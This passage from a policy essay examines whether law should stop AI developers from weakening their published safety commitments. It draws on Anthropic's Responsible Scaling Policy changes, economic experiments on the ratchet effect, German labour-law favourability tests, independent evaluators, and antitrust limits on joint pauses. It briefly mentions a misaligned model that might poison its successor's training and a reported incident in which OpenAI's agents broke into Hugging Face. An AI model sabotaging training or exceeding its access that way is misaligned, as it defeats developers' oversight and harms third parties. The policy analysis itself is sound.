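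Anthropic's experience is the best evidence on this from AI. In September 2023 it became the first developer to publish a safety framework, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came partly from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as a first step.

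Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026.

### The case for letting firms revise

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, its models were essentially chatbots. It planned to add stricter safeguards whenever tests showed that a model had become more dangerous, but the tests turned out to be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) gives biological weapons as an example. The company's models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company then supported a laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available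 by the time they finish.

Some of the later promises were probably more than any single company could keep. Many people understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would eventually protect its model weights from hackers working for powerful states. Anthropic now cites a report from the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

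A badly chosen promise can also do harm. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting its weights took effort away from many smaller security improvements. Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. He also describes strong pressure to conclude that models were still below the next danger threshold, because crossing it would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a legal lock would increase this pressure, since a company that couldn't remove the pause from its policy could avoid pausing only by judging its model to be below the threshold.

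Rivals also may not make the same promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

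This argument works only if the developer is safer than whoever would overtake it, and every developer can claim that. Still, any rule that locks in each company's own promises has a weakness, because it would bind the companies that promised most and leave a rival that promised nothing unbound. A legal minimum for every developer doesn't have this problem.

Karnofsky also gives the most direct evidence that locking in commitments discourages firms from making them. He had always expected to revise the 2023 policy, and it frustrated him that people saw any loosening as dishonourable. He writes that if he had thought about later changes that way, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start. This is one person's account of what he would have done, in an essay defending a change he had pushed for. Still, he was closely involved in designing these policies, and economic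 theory predicts the same reaction.

### Promises that become expensive

Companies usually want to drop a promise when it becomes expensive to keep, as the truck manufacturers did in California. For frontier AI, that may also be the most dangerous time. More capable models need stronger safeguards, which usually cost more, and close competition makes any delay more harmful to the company.

Anthropic's (2026) published log of policy changes contains a small example. In May 2025 the company narrowed its next security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, having previously expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. It began applying the standard to its models the same month. Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic to stop technically skilled employees with authorised access in the time available. He may well be right, but outsiders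 learned of the exclusion only when the standard was about to apply.

People also rely on promises. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The same commenter had told employees that no company could achieve security against state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change this commitment before it had to meet it. If outsiders could predict this, ignorance only partly explains why the company made the commitment. A lock might have made the company check what it could deliver before it promised anything.

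Some of the promises that a lock discourages are no loss, because the company would have withdrawn them anyway. Withdrawn promises also make other companies' promises less believable. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any lab worthless.

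Anthropic's defenders can point out that its pledge to pause was never unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exception widened. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

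OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and it says its safeguards will remain more protective than the other developer's.

Exceptions like these would let a law lock in a promise without forcing a company to keep it no matter what its rivals did. But under both policies, the developer decides whether the exception applies. An AI law could let developers write exceptions into their promises but have a regulator decide when they apply, as with water permits.

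Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 change at first, mainly because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. They came to think the change was better than keeping a pledge the company wouldn't honour, or using the exception, which would have given Anthropic a reason to understate the extra risk. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. Its starting point used to be strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals did less, but is now weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting that came with them.

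#### What Anthropic has tightened since

The February policy introduced regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a published list of safety goals. These goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. By April it had met two of them, and it replaced one with more detailed goals.

Later that month Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. The trust can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also promises to disclose every redaction in the public reports and says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations where the policy doesn't require a pause.

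One change instead narrowed a commitment. In February, Anthropic promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who have its regular security clearance. By July, it promised them only to "a large number" of employees, at least 200, with minimally redacted versions for the rest.

This record suggests that companies don't only weaken their promises when they are free to revise them. Revision is also harder than it may look. Karnofsky began pushing for the 2026 rewrite a year before it came out, so the company's reputation seems to have acted as a weak lock, delaying the loss of the pledge to pause but not preventing it.

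### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied a similar problem in factories, called the ratchet effect. People hold back because good performance now will bring harder targets later. In 1980 Martin Weitzman modelled this for planned economies, where officials based next year's target on this year's output.

Suppose a planner pays a factory £1 for each unit above its target, takes back £1 for each unit below, and each year moves the target halfway towards the latest output. If the factory makes ten extra units this year, it earns an extra £10, but next year's target will be five units higher. If output then returns to normal, the factory loses £5 that year, £2.50 the year after, then £1.25, and so on. These losses eventually add up to almost £10, so a patient manager has little reason to make the extra units.

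In 1988 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed the problem for a regulator and a firm that knows its own costs better than the regulator does. If the firm shows that it can operate at low cost, the regulator will pay it less in future, so an efficient firm has a reason to look inefficient. The problem arises because the regulator can't commit to ignoring what it learns.

An anti-backsliding rule is milder than this, because it doesn't require developers to do more than they have already done. But it still makes adopting strong safeguards today more expensive, since developers will have to keep them even if the cost rises.

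#### Testing it in the laboratory

The ratchet effect is hard to measure in real workplaces because researchers rarely know how much people could have produced. Experiments partly solve this. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, had participants play workers and firms over two periods. Each worker had high or low ability, which the firm couldn't see, and chose high or low output. The firm then effectively chose how much rent to charge the worker. Many high-ability workers chose low output in the first period to avoid the higher rent.

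The effect almost disappeared when the researchers added competition, whether between workers or between firms. That is only mildly reassuring for AI law, because a developer can't easily find another regulator the way a worker can look for another employer if their firm takes advantage of their effort.

In that experiment, people only chose an output from a menu. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had participants at Texas Tech University do a real task for two periods, with payment for each unit they completed. There were four versions:

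| Version | When the second-period pay rate fell | Did people hold back in the first period? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Never | They had no reason to |
| Individual | If that person produced too much | Yes, strongly |
| Group | If the group produced too much | Very little |
| Group that could talk first | If the group produced too much | Yes |

The baseline showed how much people could produce when high output couldn't hurt them. In the group version without discussion, each person could work at full speed and hope the others would hold back, while groups that could talk were able to coordinate.

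A regulator might therefore base requirements on what the whole industry does, so that no developer's own effort much affects its future duties. This would probably work less well for frontier AI than in an industry with many firms, because only a few companies train frontier models and the leading ones belong to the same industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

Cardella and Depew also found that people who held back in the first period were less productive in the second, probably because they had practised less. Similarly, a developer that does less safety testing to limit its future duties will learn less about how to test.

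Other evidence is mixed. In an experiment by David Cooper and colleagues, whose participants included managers of real Chinese firms, participants playing productive firms held back to avoid harder targets. Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer found that workers at a tree-planting company planted less during a trial period when low output could raise their future pay rate. But a study of contracts between American landowners and tenant farmers found little sign of the effect. In another experiment, by Ananish Chaudhuri, most people didn't hold back. The participants who set the quotas seldom raised them after seeing good performance, so holding back would have gained the others little.

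None of these experiments tested a rule against lowering a safeguard. They make it plausible that such a rule would reduce early promises, but they can't show by how much.

### A two-period example

A simple model shows what determines the size of the effect. Suppose a developer chooses to buy *s* thousand hours of outside testing in each of two periods. Testing brings a benefit of *s*, perhaps because customers trust the developer more, and costs ½*ks*². In the first period *k* is 1. In the second it is 1 or 4, with equal chance, and the developer finds out which before choosing *s* again.

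If the developer can revise freely, it chooses its level of testing, *s*, separately in each period. A little more testing brings a benefit of 1 per unit and costs *ks* per unit, so the developer stops at *s* = 1/*k*. Testing starts at 1, stays there if the cost stays low (*k* = 1), and falls to 0.25 if the cost rises (*k* = 4).

If the law locks in the first level, the developer can do more later but not less. Each extra unit at the start then also commits it to that unit in the costly case, which happens half the time. The developer stops when

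1 − *s* + ½(1 − 4*s*) = 0,

which gives *s* = 0.5. It would like to cut to 0.25 in the costly case but can't.

Suppose a regulator lifts the lock in a random half of the costly cases. The lock then matters only a quarter of the time, so the ½ becomes ¼ and the developer starts at 0.625.

| Rule | Hours at first | Later, if still cheap | Later, if costly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free revision | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,625 |
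| Full lock | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,250 |
| Relief in half the costly cases | 625 | 1,000 | 250 with relief, 625 without | 1,344 |

Under the full lock, the public gets 500 fewer hours of testing at the start. It gets 250 more hours later in the costly case, which happens half the time, so the average gain is 125 hours. The lock is therefore worth having only if an hour of later testing protects people more than four times as much as an hour at the start. That is a demanding condition, though it could hold for frontier AI if later models are much more dangerous.

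The number four comes from assuming that costs might quadruple. If costs could at most double, the developer would start at 750 hours under a full lock, and an hour of later testing would need to be worth only twice as much. Locks therefore make the most sense for safeguards whose future costs are fairly predictable.

Random relief is a compromise that is never the best of the three rules. The full lock is better if later testing is worth more than four times as much, and free revision is better if it's worth less. But relief works much better if the regulator can tell when a safeguard has stopped being useful. Suppose the safeguard is no longer useful in half of the costly cases, and the regulator grants relief only in those. The developer still starts at 625 hours, and it keeps all 625 whenever people still need the testing. The public does better than under the full lock in both periods.

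The model leaves out what the developer learns from early testing, which makes the lock look better than it should. It also assumes that the law locks in what the developer does. If the law locked in only written promises, the developer could promise 250 hours, do 1,000, and cut back to 250 when the cost rose, just as it would without a lock.

### Promises that nobody enforced

The model assumes that a developer keeps a promise until revising it. The White House commitments of 2023 show how companies behave when there are no penalties and no system for monitoring whether they keep their promises. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights.

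In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

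The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. All sixteen companies had published information about their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

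These scores measure what companies published, which may be less than what they did. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. Some scores were also too high. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, since they had nothing to label.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments.

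The results still weaken the argument that locking would sacrifice ambitious promises, because part of what looked ambitious was just vague. Companies promised to "advance" privacy, for example, and the researchers had to invent their own test for whether the companies had done so. An anti-backsliding rule would give companies another reason to write this way, because it is hard to prove that a vague promise has become weaker. Wang and colleagues want commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it, and a legal lock would need the same detail to work.

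### Locking in what firms already do

Anthropic's 2026 policy contains a voluntary anti-backsliding rule. The company says it will keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, or replace them with "equally or more robust measures", whatever its rivals do. It had been running these safeguards for nine months when it made the promise, so in the model's terms it could predict their costs. It left its goals for future safeguards open to change.

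A law could make the same distinction by requiring developers to keep the safeguards they already use, unless a regulator agreed that they were no longer needed, but letting them revise their long-term goals after giving public reasons. This would preserve much of the ambition that Karnofsky wants to protect, because a company could announce a difficult goal without being bound to it for ever.

Safeguards that a developer has announced but not yet used would still need some protection, as the air-conditioner case showed. The law could protect them by also locking in any promise about a named model or a fixed date. A developer that promises outside testing before it releases its next model should know fairly well what the testing will cost, so it needs much less freedom to change its mind.

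## Who decides which safeguard is stronger?

Anthropic has promised to replace its current protections against misuse only with "equally or more robust measures", which leaves open who decides what counts as equal. Any one-way rule needs a favourability test, a method for deciding whether a change gives more protection or less. The test is easy when the rule concerns a single number, since a wage of $20 an hour is better than one of $16.90. But many changes improve one thing and worsen another, like the home warranty that lasted longer but gave the buyer less time to report defects.

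### Three ways to compare

German labour lawyers know this problem well, because section 4(3) of the Collective Agreements Act lets a contract depart from a union agreement in the worker's favour. Suppose a union agreement provides €20 an hour, 30 days of holiday and a €500 holiday bonus. A full-time worker's contract offers €22, 25 days and a €1,000 bonus. There are three ways to compare them, and each gives the worker something different:

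| Method | What the judge compares | What the worker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Term by term | Each item separately | €22, 30 days, €1,000 |
| Groups of related terms | Pay with pay, and holiday together with the holiday bonus | €22, 30 days, €500 |
| Whole package | Everything at once | €22, 25 days, €1,000 |

In the second row, the worker would lose five days of holiday worth €880 in pay and gain €500, so the union's holiday terms apply. In the third row, the higher wage is worth €4,160 a year for a 40-hour week, which is more than the lost days are worth, so the whole contract stands.

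Comparing term by term makes it hard to hide a cut, but it also blocks useful trades. An employer who offers more money for less holiday ends up owing the extra money and the full holiday, so it probably won't make the offer, even to a worker who would prefer the money. Comparing whole packages allows the trade, but someone has to put a value on every term, and an employer can pad the package with promises that cost little or that nobody can value. Grouping terms is a compromise, but it gives both sides a reason to argue about which terms belong in which group.

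Germany's Federal Labour Court compares an employment contract with a union agreement by groups of related terms, and it treats working hours and the pay for them as one group (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2015). If the contract isn't clearly better for the worker, the union agreement applies.

#### The Burda case

The court's best-known refusal to compare across groups came in a dispute over jobs. In 1996 Burda Druck, a printing company in Offenburg, agreed with its works council to lengthen the working week from 35 hours to 39. Two of the extra hours were unpaid and the other two carried no overtime bonus. The company also cut bonuses for night, Sunday and holiday work. In return it guaranteed jobs until the end of 2000. Eurofound's *Court acknowledges unions' right to bring cases against companies* (1999) reports that, by the company's account, more than 95% of its about 1,200 employees accepted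 the change to their contracts.

Staff were now working 39 hours for 37 hours' pay, so their hourly pay had fallen by about 5% even before the cuts to bonuses. The media union, IG Medien, sued. Burda replied that the new terms were more favourable than the union agreement because keeping a job is always better for a worker than losing it.

In April 1999 the Federal Labour Court rejected this argument. It held that the favourability principle allowed comparisons only between similar things, and that weighing job security against hours and pay was like comparing "apples with pears". The court also let the union bring the case, although the lower courts had said that only individual employees could. This mattered because employees who had just agreed to the pact were unlikely to challenge it. The court sent the case back without a final ruling because it was still unclear whether Burda belonged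 to the employers' association that had signed the union agreement.

The ruling infuriated employers. Reinhard Göhner of the German employers' confederation said it made such pacts "nearly impossible", and objected that a union could now block a deal that the employer, the works council and most of the staff wanted. This was a serious objection because unemployment was high.

But if a job guarantee could justify any cut, an employer could get out of any union agreement by threatening layoffs first. The guarantee is worth more if layoffs are likely, and the employer knows far more about that than its workers do. Under the ruling, the union could still have allowed the trade through an opening clause, so in effect the court decided that the trade needed the union's approval, not just the employees' consent.

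A frontier developer that drops a safeguard to keep up with less careful rivals argues, much as Burda did, that people should accept less protection now because they would be worse off if the developer fell behind. Under the Burda approach, the developer would have to persuade a regulator to allow the exception, and couldn't simply count its own survival as a safety benefit.

### When AI safeguards conflict

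Holiday and wages can both be converted into money, but AI safeguards have no common unit, so the whole-package method is even easier to abuse with them. A better approach might be to group safeguards by the risk they reduce, such as criminal misuse, theft of the model's weights, or a model acting against its developer's intentions. A developer could then trade one safeguard for another within a group but not between groups.

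#### Vetted users or wider scrutiny

Suppose a developer restricts a powerful model to fifty vetted companies. Fewer criminals can reach it, but fewer outside researchers can look for its faults. In the extreme case, only the developer's own staff can use the model. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes a November 2026 agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will spend six weeks inside OpenAI and can examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish results about that model.

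Restricting a model to vetted customers doesn't make it safe, because vetting doesn't address risks from the company's own use of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to poison the training of its successor.

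If the law compared whole packages of safeguards, the developer could offer the restriction to vetted users as compensation for shutting out independent researchers. If it grouped safeguards by risk, the developer would have to keep both the restriction and researchers' access, which it could often do by adding the researchers to the list of vetted users.

#### Publication or secrecy

A report explaining exactly how a model helped design a pathogen shouldn't be public. But secrecy can hide weak evidence, and developers have commercial reasons to want it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the risk of helping malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything.

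Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, show how hard it can be to rank the terms of such agreements. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), assessed part of Anthropic's report on the dangers of its own models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal risk report.

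METR saw far more of Anthropic's private data for a second study, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Slowing down rivals might make the world safer, but it also benefits Anthropic commercially.

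The first review had no redactions. The second used much better evidence, but readers couldn't see most of it. The terms on access and redactions belong in one group because an evaluator who sees more secrets will usually have more to leave out, so comparing only one of the terms would give a misleading answer.

Someone who has seen the full text can also check whether the redactions were reasonable. In a March review, METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report and judged the cuts by four criteria, including how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were convincing. Evaluators can negotiate limits in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its agreement with OpenAI. Under that agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.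 Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

#### Longer testing or a faster repair

Suppose a law requires four weeks of outside testing before a developer releases a new version of a model. Users then find a trick that gets about ten dangerous answers a day out of the current version, and the developer has a fix two days later. Users will get about 300 dangerous answers if the fix has to go through the four weeks of testing, compared with about 20 if the developer releases it immediately.

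But the fix might introduce a worse flaw. Say there is a 5% chance that it lets through 200 dangerous answers a day for the next four weeks, and that testing would have caught this. The expected number of dangerous answers from releasing early is then 20 + 0.05 × 200 × 28 = 300, the same as for waiting. Releasing early is better only if the chance is below 5%, which is hard to know without testing.

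A grouped comparison would at least allow the trade, because both safeguards address the same risk. The law could let a developer release a narrow repair immediately and finish the tests afterwards, as long as the new version added no capabilities. Better still, the developer might be able to switch off the affected feature until the tests are done.

The right balance can also change suddenly, because keeping a software flaw secret protects people much less once attackers know about it. OpenAI makes no firm promise about when it will publish flaws it finds in other people's software, but one of its grounds for publishing is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

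### Choosing a judge

Four kinds of judge could apply the test:

| Judge | Knowledge | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Little technical expertise, but can hear experts from both sides | Often years | Strong |
| Regulator | Depends on its staff and its access to the developer | Weeks or months, if the law sets a deadline | Fairly strong, but open to lobbying and political pressure |
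| Independent evaluator | Potentially deep, if it gets enough access | Weeks or months | Depends on who pays it and controls its access |
| Developer | The most | Hours or days | None |

Courts are too slow to make the first decision. In the German case, a Berlin court first ruled in August 2012, and the final decision came more than two and a half years later, in 2015. The same worker and employer were back before the Federal Labour Court in 2018. A frontier developer would have replaced its model several times by then.

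The developer has the opposite problem. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report estimating that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, with a central figure just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

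In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Honest people could disagree about a figure so close to the threshold, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company that would have to act on it. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly broad questions.

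OpenAI accepts the general point. In its account of external testing, it says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation".

#### How independent are the evaluators?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

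METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it can still judge the company critically. But they don't resolve the complaint about authority, because METR can say that a model may have crossed a threshold but can't make Anthropic act.

Developers also control what evaluators see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot with Transluce much more restrictive. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes, but it is a weaker safeguard if it doesn't challenge OpenAI.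 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit isn't overseeing the company as closely as it should.

Another problem is who pays the evaluator. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports that view.

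A regulator has the authority that evaluators lack, but its judgement can change with the government, as it did when the EPA relabelled California's waivers. Dividing the job would probably work best. An evaluator with guaranteed access would establish the facts, a regulator would decide by a fixed deadline, and a court could review the decision later. The old safeguard would stay in place until the regulator decided, except for urgent repairs. As in the German test, a change that wasn't clearly better would fail. The developer would then have a reason to hand over its evidence quickly, because any delay would postpone its change.

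### If nobody can measure safety

Sceptics raise the more basic objection that even a well-designed institution can't tell whether one safeguard is stronger than another if experts can't agree on how to measure AI safety. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A developer could therefore pass a test on the model alone and then sell the model inside software that makes it more dangerous.

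Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

One reply is to limit the one-way rule to duties that can be measured in numbers, such as notice periods, reporting deadlines and weeks of access. Anyone can tell that a 48-hour deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than a 72-hour one, even without a theory of AI safety. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers for the longest continuous period they had given an outside evaluator to test a model before release, with options from under one week to more than five weeks. It also asked whether evaluators could publish without the company's approval. A law could use similar categories.

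The easiest things to count aren't always the most important. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Five weeks with the final version may therefore be less useful than two weeks with access to training, so the law would need to specify what evaluators can see as well as for how long. A very short reporting deadline could also produce worse reports, so the law could require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days.

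A rule limited to countable duties would leave out many important safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous requests. But it would be much harder to argue around. A developer that cut evaluators' access from five weeks to two would break the rule even if it had just installed a filter it considered better.

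## May competitors agree on stricter safeguards?

A legal floor leaves each developer free to exceed it, but developers who agree with each other to do so may break competition law. Suppose a law requires four weeks of outside testing before a release. Any company can choose to test for eight. If three rivals promise each other to test for eight, customers wait an extra month for every new model, and none of the three has to worry about losing customers to the other two during the delay. A competition authority could see this as an agreement between rivals to delay their products.

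A company that delays a release on its own may lose business to a faster rival. An agreement among competitors removes that pressure, which is why developers want one and largely why it is suspect under competition law. American competition law, known as antitrust law, exempts unions, which also raise standards across whole industries, but it doesn't exempt AI developers.

### Safety as a defence

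Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, including most that fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so courts won't consider any justification for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raises the concern that a court would treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

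Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a justification for limiting competition. The leading case is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous for a particular industry.

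Developers would probably do better to argue that a shared test helps competition, because it lets customers compare models and trust what they buy, than to try to distinguish their case from the engineers'. The engineers' rule concerned prices, while an agreement on testing concerns what a company sells, but the Court's reasoning wasn't limited to prices. Another difference is that the worst AI risks fall on people who never bought anything, and Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause for that reason.

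Companies can also use shared tests to shut out a rival's product, as in Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988). A private fire safety association wrote an electrical code that many American states and cities adopted as law. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and asked the association to approve plastic alongside steel. Steel producers argued that plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

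The steel group had followed the association's rules, and it claimed the legal protection that companies have when they lobby governments. The Supreme Court rejected that claim because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. The Court accepted that private standards can help competition, provided they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps companies with a stake in the outcome from controlling it. So if the largest developers wrote a test that only their own models could pass, calling it a safety test wouldn't protect them.

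### Europe's one-way rule for standards

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more favorable to agreements with a public purpose. Under them, a sustainability standard is unlikely to break competition law if it meets certain conditions. Any competitor must be able to help write the standard, and companies must be free not to adopt it. The companies must not exchange sensitive commercial information unless the standard requires it, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the companies involved together hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

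Another condition is a one-way rule, under which companies that adopt the standard can be bound to meet it but must remain free to do more. An agreement that every developer will test for at least eight weeks could satisfy this condition, but one requiring exactly eight weeks could not.

The guidelines mention pollution, human rights and animal welfare, among other goals, but not AI safety. Even if the Commission treated AI safety the same way, the leading developers would have to rely on the condition about price and quality, because their combined market share would be far above 20%. A common test might meet that condition, but a long joint delay probably wouldn't.

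An agreement that fails these conditions can still be lawful if it does enough good, and European law allows this more readily than US law. The customers who bear the cost must share in the benefits, but they can do so as members of the public. In the guidelines' example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. Similarly, safeguards that prevent an AI-assisted pandemic would protect people who pay for AI along with everyone else.

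Proving the benefit can be difficult. Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors once agreed to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards, a plan they called the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The Dutch competition authority objected in 2015. Its survey found that shoppers would pay about 82 cents more per kilo for the improvements, but they would cost about €1.46. The plan would also have removed cheaper chicken from the shelves. It would probably fail under the 2023 guidelines too, given its cost and how much of the market it covered.

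When the authority looked again in 2020, supermarkets had still adopted their own chicken welfare standards, which went beyond the abandoned plan. This is encouraging for promises that companies make separately. But shoppers could see a welfare label and campaigners could shame a supermarket that lacked one, whereas a customer usually can't see that an AI developer has shortened a safety test.

### Which agreements are safest?

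The legal risk in the United States depends heavily on how the agreement is designed. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer then notifies its rivals, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The table lists several versions of the scheme alongside some milder forms of cooperation.

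| Arrangement | Antitrust risk in the US | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer chooses and publishes its own safeguards | Low | Nobody has agreed to anything |
| Developers warn each other about a threat | Usually low | Each still decides what to sell, if they keep prices and release plans out of it |
| An open standards body writes a test for anyone to use | Usually low | Buyers can compare models, and each developer decides whether to use it |
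| Each developer hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Moderate | One developer's failed test can hold back another's product |
| Rivals promise each other to delay | High | It looks like an agreement to limit output |

For a pause to work, rivals need firm promises, a way to check on each other and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features would prove an illegal agreement in court. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a rival accepts that condition, the exchange starts to look like an offer and an acceptance.

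A law that makes each developer keep the promises in its published safety framework could reduce this problem, because rivals could trust those promises without agreeing to anything. California's SB 53 does this only weakly, since a developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

Even milder forms of cooperation make lawyers nervous. One example is cooperation against distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing some information about distillation through the Forum but were unsure what they could lawfully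 share, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics.

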